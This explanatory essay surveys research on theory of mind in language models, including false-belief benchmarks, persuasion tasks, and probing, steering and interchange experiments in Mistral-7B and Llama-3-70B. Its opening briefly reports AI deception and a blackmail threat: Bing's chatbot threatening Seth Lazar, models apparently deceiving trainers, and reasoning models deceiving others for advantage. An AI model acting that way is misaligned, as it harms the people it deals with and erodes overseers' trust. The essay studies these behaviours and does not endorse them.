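Tiehen also predicts that a model with a theory of mind would use it all the time, because it is so useful. The model would lie, make threats, plead or offer information in exchange for what it wants. He finds little evidence of this. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it did nothing further and had no clear aim. Tiehen accepts that regular deception or blackmail would be much better evidence of a theory of mind than any test score, and that a 2024 study of models apparently deceiving their trainers may be relevant.

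The absence of threats is weak evidence, though. Companies train their chatbots to be honest and harmless, and a person who never threatens anyone may still understand other people well. The prediction also assumes that models have goals they could advance by manipulating people.

A newer experiment found some of the behaviour that Tiehen asks for. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested whether models and people could act strategically on what they and others knew, rather than just describe it. Reasoning models readily deceived others when it was to their advantage. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting, not only by talking.

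Success at influencing people is not enough to show genuine mindreading. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associative theory of mind, which only links signs of mental states to behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. Only the causal kind lets someone plan how to change a person's behaviour by changing their mind. As the title indicates, a model may persuade people without such planning, perhaps just by producing arguments that most people find convincing.

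A better test would make the right thing to say depend on what the listener already believes. Suppose a model must persuade John, who likes only apples, to cross the room to a basket rather than go to a nearby box. If he thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, the model has to change both beliefs. If he already thinks the basket holds apples, it only has to convince him that the box holds only oranges. A model that reliably chose the right thing to tell him in new situations of this kind would be treating his beliefs as causes of his actions, whether or not it had learned about causes from text.

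## Models that name a belief correctly but mispredict the action

A model that reliably chose the right thing to tell John would be using what it had worked out about his beliefs, not just stating it. Many models correctly answer that a person is unaware of something but then predict that she will act as if she knew.

### Three questions about a can of Pringles

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, demonstrated this with stories of two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then gets three questions, each with two possible answers:

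- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Nobody can see into a Pringles can, so Mary doesn't know about the mould. She will pay, and that is reasonable. The story doesn't include what she sees or thinks, so the model has to use ordinary knowledge of cans and shops. Gu and colleagues say the question about awareness tests explicit theory of mind, while the questions about behaviour and judgment test applied theory of mind. They had language models write 3,600 stories about everyday situations, such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws, and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted.

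| Model | Aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The first four models date from 2024. Gu and colleagues added DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 later. Guessing would give 50% on every question, so confusion alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's 15.3%. It usually answered that paying was unreasonable, which would be true if Mary knew about the mould. Rewording the question didn't get GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet above 30%.

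These averages don't say directly how often a model got the belief right and the action wrong in the same story, but they set a minimum. Suppose a model is right about 95% of the beliefs and 50% of the actions. It gets the belief wrong in only 5% of the stories, so at most 5 of the 50 points of wrong actions can fall there. The other 45 must fall in stories where it got the belief right:

P(belief right and action wrong) ≥ 0.95 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.45.

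With GPT-4o's actual scores, the minimum is 46% of stories for actions and 80% for judgments. For GPT-5 it is 34% and 58%.

However, a right answer about awareness may not show that a model has worked out what the person knows. Every story is about somebody who lacks the information, so a model that always said "no" would score 100%. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 92% on awareness, while the three-billion-parameter version scored 62%. The smaller model is unlikely to be so much better at working out what people know. The right answer to the judgment question is likewise always "reasonable". Stories in which Mary has already opened the can would show whether a model distinguishes cases where she knows what is inside from cases where she doesn't.

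### The barista's milk

An older test, BigToM, does include such pairs. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) built it from a causal template for stories, in which what someone perceives leads to a belief, and the belief combines with a desire to produce an action. In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, each of which gave 25 test items.

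The template lets researchers leave out one part of the story and ask the model to supply it. A model may have to infer Noor's belief from what she saw, predict her action from what she saw, or infer her belief from what she did. Gandhi and colleagues gave credit for a false-belief story only if the model also got the true-belief version right.

| What GPT-4 had to work out | Noor's initial belief not stated | Initial belief stated |
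|---|---|---|
| Her belief, from what she saw | .97 | .90 |
| Her action, from what she saw | .79 | .90 |
| Her belief, from her action | .40 | .40 |

The gap between scores for beliefs and actions disappears when the story states what Noor believed at the start. It also nearly disappears when GPT-4 is first given one worked example, which raised its score for actions from .79 to .98. Because that example was about a belief, it couldn't have taught GPT-4 how beliefs lead to actions in general, and more likely showed it what kind of problem this was.

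The score of 40% for inferring beliefs from actions is low partly because the task is hard. In one story, Mei dives for an oyster that she thinks contains a pearl, but an octopus has already opened it and found nothing. She presumably still expects a pearl, though the story doesn't quite rule out that she saw the octopus. People got 82% of such questions right when the belief was true and 72% when it was false, so their paired score would be between 54% and 72%. GPT-4 did worse than that, and GPT-4o had similar trouble running its predictions backwards in ContainerWorld. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) later used the same three tasks to test the effect of changing a model's activations.

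GPT-4 predicted only 63% of actions correctly in SimpleToM, even though it didn't also have to get a matching story right. This was a later version of GPT-4, so the model's age doesn't explain the lower score. BigToM's stories say whether Noor sees the swap, whereas SimpleToM's leave the reader to infer what a character sees. Gu and colleagues think that words such as "sees" and "notices" prompt a model to take perception into account.

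### A missing ability or an unused one?

If models mispredict behaviour only because they need a reminder of what Mary is aware of, showing them their own answer about her awareness should help. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's answer into the prompt before asking what Mary would do. Accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy on judgments rose to 84.1% for Claude but only to 42.2% for GPT-4o.

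Telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away because the toolbox contained a dangerous animal, but its reasoning didn't address how the neighbour could know that. Adding an instruction to consider what each person was aware of raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 87% on both behaviour and judgments.

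Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared several kinds of help to find out whether models lack the ability to get from beliefs to behaviour or have it but don't use it. They tested three openly available models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B. Besides trying step-by-step reasoning and the reminder, they took one answered question about behaviour from the same family of stories and either put it in the prompt as an example or trained the model on it for three steps. The training changed only a small set of added parameters, which they reset before the next question.

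The table gives accuracy on SimpleToM, with behaviour first and judgment second.

| Help given | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% / 74.0% | 28.9% / 26.2% | 69.6% / 3.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 46.6% / 74.4% | 32.7% / 38.3% | 71.8% / 8.0% |
| Reminder | 62.0% / 85.4% | 63.2% / 34.0% | 74.8% / 17.6% |
| Answered example | 60.5% / 45.4% | 66.0% / 14.0% | 73.4% / 26.8% |
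| Brief training | 55.0% / 74.5% | 37.1% / 26.4% | 71.4% / 5.3% |
| Reminder and brief training | 66.4% / 86.4% | 69.7% / 33.7% | 77.3% / 18.7% |

Without help, Qwen answered 83.4% of the awareness questions correctly, Llama 99.4% and GPT-oss all of them. The reminder accounts for 34 of the 41 percentage points by which Llama improved on behaviour. The answered example more than doubled Llama's accuracy on behaviour but nearly halved its accuracy on judgments. GPT-oss never did better than chance on judgments, even when an example from an unrelated family of stories raised its accuracy to 42.2%.

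Saxena and colleagues find no single cause. They take the improvements as evidence that models have some competence they don't normally use, but point out that the help might also have supplied knowledge the models lacked. The remaining errors also don't prove that the models couldn't do better with other help. When the researchers read through the errors, they found models failing to apply what an example showed, making mistakes in multi-step inferences, and answering from the facts rather than from what the character knew.

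They also looked for the gap in other tests. It ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but was at most 8.5 on OpenToM. On DynToM, which follows two characters through five scenes, Qwen did 7 points better on the applied questions. We can learn little about Mary from these comparisons, because most of the applied questions in OpenToM and DynToM aren't about actions. One OpenToM question is about how full a basket is from Amir's point of view after he has watched someone take a scarf out of it. The DynToM questions are about how a character's beliefs and other mental states change from scene to scene. Even with a correct table of those states, Qwen's overall accuracy rose only from 36% to 42%, and the other two models' rose by about two points.

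Brief training on answered questions raised Llama's score on Hi-ToM, the stories about nested beliefs, from 41% to 54% and GPT-oss's from 33% to 47%. Training on the stories without the answers didn't help. A single rule, based on where the object was when someone left, answers nearly all of Hi-ToM, so the models may have learned part of that rule rather than recovered an ability.

Gu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on SimpleToM, and it got 25% of the behaviour questions and 23% of the judgments right. Saxena and colleagues report 51% and 74% for the same model and stories. Gu and colleagues had models reply with a letter, while Saxena and colleagues calculated which answer's wording was more probable under the model. If this choice can move a score from well below chance to well above it, part of the gap probably comes from how researchers obtain the answers. The three models Saxena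 and colleagues tested are also small, so their results can't explain GPT-5's scores.

### Predicting people and adapting to them

In social life, people mostly need to know what others think so that they can decide what to do themselves. *Position* (2024), which argues that existing tests of theory of mind are "broken" for language models, distinguishes two abilities. Literal theory of mind is predicting what others will do, and functional theory of mind is adapting one's own behavior to them.

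Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock. If it correctly predicts rock but plays scissors, it has the literal ability without the functional one. A model could also show the reverse, learning that paper keeps winning without ever predicting its opponent's move. *Position* reports both patterns in models playing simple games with simple partners. Similarly, in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, making predictions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff even though the predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

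Gu and colleagues give an example that connects the two abilities. Matt, a professional athlete, regularly eats at a burger restaurant whose meat contains a banned growth hormone. His AI assistant has read about the contamination. If it assumes that Matt knows too, it will wrongly predict that he will refuse the burger, and so it won't warn him. But an assistant could correctly predict that Matt will eat the burger and still not warn him.

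Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, list three explanations for such failures. The model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it without prompting, or may represent the other person's belief without any connection to how it chooses its actions. They think models may use what they know about minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. This would explain why reminders help and why models sometimes treat characters with true beliefs as mistaken. They suggest testing the third explanation by changing a model's internal representation of a partner's belief during a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, which nobody has done as far as they know.

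### Making someone believe something

In the 2026 study *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, the model has to give a character a false belief by moving people and objects, rather than read that Anne moved the marble. Characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have observed. One goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

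The researchers combined up to three such goals in one task and set the tasks in five places, including a hotel and a military base. Every task also had a question version, in which the model read a story in which the goal was achieved and answered a question about each part of it. After passing two practice tasks, forty people attempted the acting version using a click-and-drag display. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved at least one false belief.

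| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as good as GPT-5 at saying what characters believed but much worse at getting characters to hold those beliefs. Planning may explain part of the difference, since one wrong move can ruin a task with several goals. General planning ability probably doesn't explain all of it, because these models did much better when all the beliefs they had to produce were true. But producing a false belief also requires ordering the moves more carefully, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well the models use beliefs.

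In 74 tasks, GPT-5 achieved the goal by acting but got at least one of the matching questions wrong. If its successes at acting and answering were unrelated, we would expect about 81 such tasks. If a single ability were behind both, the same tasks should have been hard in both versions, unless most of GPT-5's errors were random slips.

The researchers also suggest that models may rely on associations with particular words, because the models' scores varied more from place to place than people's did. This evidence is weak for GPT-5 on the false-belief tasks, where its pass rate varied by about four percentage points between places. With 88 tasks in each place, chance alone would produce roughly that much variation.

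Acting successfully doesn't rule out a heuristic either. A model could achieve the goal about Olivia by following a simple recipe of showing the person the object, sending them away, and then moving it. This recipe would not be enough for goals about what one person thinks another believes, or for tasks that combine goals whose moves interfere with one another. But GPT-5 passed between 60% and 70% of the false-belief tasks that combined three to five goals, so it was probably not just following this recipe.

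### Does an attribution have to guide anything?

Some would say that a model which answers "Mary doesn't know" and then predicts that she will report the mould hasn't attributed ignorance to her, because part of not knowing about the mould is not reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's third requirement for mindreading, a grasp of how attitudes relate to one another, supports this view. An interpretationist would add that if we credited the model with understanding that Mary is unaware, we would expect it to predict that she pays, and we would often be wrong.

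The other answer starts from the difference between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). Van Duijn and colleagues note that a child may fail a false-belief test because she misunderstands the wording, and that people who know the rules of chess still find it hard to play out moves in their heads. Adults also fail to use what they know about other people's views. Gu and colleagues cite the psychologist Ian Apperly, who separates inferring what someone else can see from remembering it and using it. In a laboratory task, a "director" who can't see some of the objects tells participants which one to pick, and adults make many errors involving the objects hidden from the director. According to Saxena and colleagues, some clinical groups can identify other people's beliefs but have trouble using them to predict behaviour. Few would conclude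 that these people don't attribute mental states.

Attributing a belief to someone doesn't seem to require using it in every prediction or action, but it does seem to require being able to use it in some. Someone who knows that Tom hasn't heard about his surprise party may still mention it in front of him. We would call that a slip, because at other times the same person lowers their voice when Tom walks in and makes up an excuse when he asks about the cake. If they said "Tom doesn't know" but never did or predicted anything that depended on it, we would wonder what they meant by "know".

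By this standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about awareness look like attributions, since it predicted nearly all the actions correctly when given its own answer. GPT-oss-20B is harder to classify because it said that every character was unaware and predicted about 70% of the actions correctly, but judged almost all the actions unreasonable. It may not understand well what ignorance excuses, or it may read "reasonable" as asking whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. One could test this by asking whether Mary is to blame, once when she couldn't have seen the mould and once when she had already opened the can.

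## Belief signals inside Mistral-7B: reading them and changing them

A model's answers about Mary can only suggest that it internally represents what she knows. Researchers can look for that representation directly in an openly available model, because they can record and change any of its activations. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found activations in Mistral-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, that indicated what a character believed. When they changed these activations, the model answered more questions about beliefs correctly.

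### Reading a belief with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about a text from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Researchers fit the weights to stories whose answers they know, then test the probe on other stories. The weights also give a direction: moving the activations along it raises the probe's prediction.

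Zhu and colleagues used BigToM, the test with Noor and the swapped milk. They gave Mistral a story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the model's activations at the last token. They trained separate probes for each of Mistral's 1,024 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would think it was true.

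The best head predicted the truth of the statement with 97.8% accuracy and the character's belief with 78.3%, where chance is 50%. Most heads did no better than chance on the character's belief. The 78.3% is notable because whether Noor believes the statement depends on both which milk it mentions and whether she saw the swap. If a head registered only one of these, the probe would be no more accurate than chance.

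Still, the researchers chose what the probe would detect, and Mistral may never use the information the probe finds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also distinguishes information present in a model from information the model uses.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. People take different risks depending on whether their earlier gains and losses have been settled or are still only on paper. A direction in Gemma's activations distinguished the two situations, even in new prompts. But when Walsh and Barkett pushed the activations along that direction, the median change in Gemma's bets was zero at every strength they tried.

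### When a state counts as a representation

The philosopher Cameron Yetman offers a more exact account of what a probe leaves out. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a state *R* of a system *S* to represent a feature *z*:

- **Information:** *R* carries information about *z*.
- **Exploitability:** *S* can use that information.
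- **Behaviour:** using it enables *S* to behave robustly in ways related to *z*.
- **Role:** *R* plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, meaning that it is part of what causes it.

Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets that its owner can use to navigate. If the owner could only use the map to mop up milk, that information would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner doesn't use the map for anything to do with ink.

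The information in the first condition is mutual information, defined as

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If Noor is equally likely to believe a statement or not, the uncertainty is one bit. A probe that is right 78.3% of the time leaves at most 0.75 bits, so Mistral's best head carries at least a quarter of a bit about the character's belief. By the same calculation, the best head for truth carries at least 0.85 bits.

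### Pushing the activations

To find out whether these activations affect Mistral's answers, Zhu and colleagues used steering, which adds something to a model's activations while it is writing:

new activation = old activation + *ασθ*.

Here *θ* is the chosen direction, *σ* is how much the activations normally vary along it, and *α* is the strength of the push. They steered the 16 heads where the probes worked best.

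They tried the directions from the two probes, pushing towards "the character believes this" or away from "this is true". They also trained a probe to distinguish the four combinations of truth and belief, and pushed towards "the character believes this and it is false". The table shows the share of story pairs in which Mistral was right both when the character saw the change and when she didn't.

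| Direction of the push | Her belief, from what she saw | Her action, from what she saw | Her belief, from her action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .31 | .26 | .16 |
| Random | .32 | .25 | .14 |
| She believes it | .29 | .25 | .15 |
| Away from the truth | .41 | .25 | .26 |
| She believes it and it is false | .58 | .31 | .41 |

Steering along the last direction nearly doubled the score on belief questions, while a random direction barely changed it. But accuracy on belief questions in true-belief stories fell from .95 to .85, which makes sense because the direction pushes Mistral towards false beliefs in particular, not towards whatever the character believes. In one story, Ravi watches a monkey eat his ripe mangoes. Mistral correctly answered that he believed they were gone, but after steering it answered that he believed they were still there.

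Changing the belief signals did more harm when Mistral had to infer beliefs from actions. Accuracy on true-belief stories fell from .91 to .61, and average accuracy across both kinds of story fell slightly, although Mistral got both stories right in more pairs. The share of pairs with both stories wrong rose from 3% to 36%. Many of these errors were probably answers in a format the grader couldn't parse, a side effect that Zhu and colleagues mention for belief questions.

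Answer format also explains part of steering's success. Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's 100 answers about false beliefs, and Zhu and colleagues print all of them. In 13, Mistral had already written the right belief beside the wrong letter. In one story, for example, a fox steals eggs from Carlos's nest without his seeing it. Mistral chose option (a), that Carlos believes the fox has taken the eggs, but wrote next to it that he believes the nest contains eggs. If those 13 answers had counted as correct, steering would have corrected only 20. Steering also spoiled ten answers in true-belief stories, but three of those gave the correct letter in the wrong format.

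The same kind of steering worked less well on DeepSeek-7B, another small model. Its accuracy rose from .47 to .74 on false beliefs but fell from .73 to .63 on true ones. The paired score rose only from .37 to .38, while steering in a random direction gave .40. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek choose the outdated belief more often, whether or not the character had seen the change.

### Does Mistral represent what Noor believes?

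Mistral meets Yetman's information condition in some form, but it is less clear what the information is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here a pattern of activations, from its content, which might be that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. But in these false-belief stories, the character believes what used to be true, so the direction that worked best could partly track how things were earlier.

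Some of the steered answers suggest that the direction may track what used to be true. Mistral wrote that a teacher believed his projector was ready to use "before the power outage", and that a gardener who had seen branches snap off his tree believed "initially" that they were still there. A better test would include beliefs that were never true. If a coworker lied to Noor about what was in the pitcher, a direction that tracked the past would not help Mistral name her belief.

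Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probes did well on the original statements, but some scored below chance on negated versions. They had probably learned to detect something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples, which is a familiar problem with probes.

Exploitability is easier to establish. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too. Likewise, the rest of Mistral's network should be able to use information that a linear probe can extract. Steering supports this, since later parts of the network respond to the change.

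The behaviour condition is harder to meet. Before steering, Mistral got 31% of the belief pairs right, and random guessing would get 25%. Yetman doesn't require the behaviour to succeed, because someone who always holds a map the wrong way round gets lost in a way that still depends on the map. But Mistral's answers depended little on what the character had seen. It usually reported the facts, although the 13 answers with the wrong letter suggest that it tracked beliefs somewhat better than its score indicates. Steering therefore produced much of the behaviour that the representation was supposed to explain.

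As for role, the experiment shows that these activations can influence Mistral's answers, but not how much they normally do. Similarly, pushing a clock's minute hand changes the time it shows, even though the hand doesn't keep the time. Steering may also give the activations values they would never have when the model reads a story.

Yetman doesn't claim that the four conditions are necessary, so Mistral's failure to meet them doesn't prove that it lacks a representation of Noor's belief. The evidence seems to support, at most, the conclusion that Mistral contains information from which it could compute her belief, but makes little use of that information unless someone intervenes.

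### Why the predicted actions barely change

If Mistral predicts Noor's action from its representation of her belief, changing that representation should also change the prediction. But steering raised the paired score for actions only from .26 to .31. If this test had 100 pairs, as the belief test did, that is a gain of five pairs, which might not recur with another hundred stories.

Zhu and colleagues found this direction by training new probes on statements about actions. They also tested the link more directly by using the direction found with belief statements on action questions, and the paired score rose to .33. In false-belief stories, accuracy on actions rose by 10 percentage points, while using the same direction on belief questions raised accuracy on beliefs by 33 points.

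At least three explanations are possible. Mistral may predict actions mostly from the facts, as many models seemed to do with Mary and the mouldy Pringles. The direction may affect how Mistral judges statements about beliefs without changing anything it uses to predict behaviour. Or Mistral may use the belief but often fail to infer what follows from it. Researchers could narrow this down by telling Mistral in words what Noor believes. If it then predicted her action correctly, but not when they only steered it, the steering would not be having the effect a belief should have.

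The direction from BigToM did improve Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs in ToMi, from 63.8% to 71.0%. ToMi is an older test with short stories about moved objects, and its questions are closer to predicting where someone will look. The signal therefore has some connection to predictions about behaviour. But part of attributing a belief is seeing what it would lead someone to do, and on this evidence the signal contributes little to that.

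### Results with other models

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to models of different sizes. According to van Duijn and colleagues' summary, larger models and those trained to follow instructions had better belief representations. The signal for what was true stayed fairly stable when the wording of the prompt changed, but the signal for what someone else believed was sensitive even to changes that should not matter. This sensitivity counts against the robustness Yetman asks for. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar signals in models that process images as well as text.

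Steering has also raised scores on a newer model, though the result is hard to interpret. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 false-belief questions from BigToM, and its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Steering corrected 217 answers, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong. Each question has two options, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is higher than Gemma scored even with steering. Steering may therefore only have made Gemma's answers more random, and the results don't include true-belief stories that could rule this out.

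Chulo and Joshi also probed for 45 kinds of mental activity, such as perceiving emotions and questioning assumptions. Signals for emotion became stronger after steering, while several for analysis became weaker. They conclude that emotional understanding underlies the model's theory of mind. A simpler reading is that steering changed many things at once, and nothing shows that the emotional signals caused the corrected answers.

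A failed attempt at steering can be misleading too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best one for changing it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average activations for the two classes, such as true and false answers. Zhu and colleagues steered along the probes' weights, which may be why steering towards "the character believes this" had no effect.

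Another reason for caution, according to Yetman, is that an answer may have more than one sufficient cause. If lightning and a grease fire would each burn down a house, preventing one won't save it. Similarly, if either of two signals is enough to produce a model's answer, the model might still give that answer after researchers change one of them.

### Removing a signal instead of adding one

We learn more about what a model does when left alone by removing something it has computed for itself. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true.

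They found that one part of the activations, the slot, holds a colour, and another, the router, acts at the end of the question to select the believed colour or the real one. They located the slot by copying activations from one text into another and checking whether the answer changed to the first text's colour. Changes to the slot that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87–95% of their usual effect. Anyone who changed the slot and asked only about beliefs could easily have mistaken it for a representation of belief.

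The experiment also shows that a probe can be misleading. In one version of the Qwen2.5 model, a probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the slot at that word did not select between them.

Steele and colleagues then removed the router's signal while the model processed an unaltered text. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, correct answers about the believed colour fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing the corresponding signal for reality reduced correct answers about the real colour from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random part of the activations of the same size had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, though it had answered fewer questions correctly before the removal. This is much stronger evidence than successful steering that the signals play a role in normal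 processing, because the models evidently depended on them.

The router may not be specific to minds. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports that models use the same arrangement for fiction, other times and counterfactuals. This needn't count against mindreading, since people may also use one ability to track both what Anna thinks and what happens in a novel. But the texts in the removal experiment state Anna's belief outright, and the model only has to name a colour, not predict what she will do.

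In other texts, the model had to infer a belief from what someone saw. Carol sees one of two people paint a cup. When Steele and colleagues changed which person she saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer to match in 99% of cases. They didn't locate the activations responsible for that inference. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces the inference as part of a whole algorithm.

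## How Llama-3-70B works out who believes what

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues propose a step-by-step account of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 80 layers, answers questions about what characters believe. They tested the account by moving activations from one story into another and predicting how the model's answers would change.

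In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to identify what one of them believes a container holds. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee. Bob has no belief about the cup, because nothing suggests that he saw her fill it, so the right answer about him is "unknown". Some versions add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he also believes that the cup contains coffee.

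### Order labels and lookbacks

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story:

| Label | Character | Container | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | bottle | beer |
| 2 | Carla | cup | coffee |

The labels are patterns of activations that represent an item's place in the order, regardless of its name. If David and a jug replaced Bob and the bottle, David would be character 1 and the jug would be container 1.

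The model uses these labels to find information, in a process that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It works rather like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to your coat, gives you the other half, and later finds the coat by matching the two. In the model, one copy of a label (the address) stays at an earlier word with some information (the payload), and another copy (the pointer) goes to a later word. Attention heads match the pointer to the address and bring the payload to the later word.

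The matching is a matter of multiplication. For a later word *t*, an attention head computes a list of numbers *q*ₜ, and for each earlier word *s* a list *k*ₛ. The amount of information it takes from *s* is proportional to

exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists. A pointer and its matching address give a large product. If the expression in brackets is 8 for the matching word and 1 for another word, the head takes about 1,100 times as much from the match.

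Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer with two lookbacks:

1. **The binding lookback finds the right drink label.** At the word "coffee", the model has stored the labels "character 2" and "container 2" as an address, with "drink 2" as the payload. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the same two labels reach the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". They match the address and bring "drink 2" to the colon.
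2. **The answer lookback finds the drink itself.** "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer. It matches the label at "coffee" and brings back the word.

The model processes the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours storing labelled information that many different questions could use.

### Swapping activations between stories

An interchange intervention tests such an account by running the model on two stories, an original and a counterfactual. Researchers replace some of the activations in the original run with those from the counterfactual run and record the model's answer. They also make the corresponding change in the proposed algorithm, for example by replacing "drink 2" with "drink 1", and work out the answer it would give.

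The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm agree:

accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ [*N*(*o*, *c*) = *A*(*o*, *c*)].

Here *o* is the original story, *c* is the counterfactual, *N* is the network's answer after the swap and *A* is the algorithm's. The bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Prakash and colleagues used *n* = 80 pairs of stories in each test.

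The score is based on causal abstraction. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing its matching part. Unlike steering Mistral, swapping inserts only activations that the model itself produced for some story.

### An answer that is right for neither story

The most informative swap uses the original story and a counterfactual in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with another drink. Both stories end with the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, so the right answer is "coffee" for the original and "tea" for the counterfactual. The researchers copied the activations at the final colon from the counterfactual into the original, one layer at a time.

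| Layer of the swap | What the colon should hold | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | the label "drink 1" | beer |
| After 56 | the word "tea" | tea |

The model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the true rate for such stories is probably above 96%. The answer is unsurprising because the copied activations already contain it by then.

But "beer" is wrong for the original story and doesn't appear in the counterfactual, so the copied activations can't have supplied the word. They seem to have supplied "drink 1", which was tea in the counterfactual, and the model then looked up drink 1 in the original. The model made this change consistently between layers 34 and 52, which suggests the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

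Because the original story has only two drinks, a swap that merely made the model less likely to answer "coffee" could also produce "beer". Prakash and colleagues repeated the tests with three characters, containers and drinks on another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found the same two lookbacks, which makes this alternative explanation less likely.

Researchers tested the binding lookback using a counterfactual with the same two sentences in the opposite order. They copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the counterfactual to the same words in the original, so each drink kept its name but got the other's labels. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when the activations were copied in layers 33 to 38.

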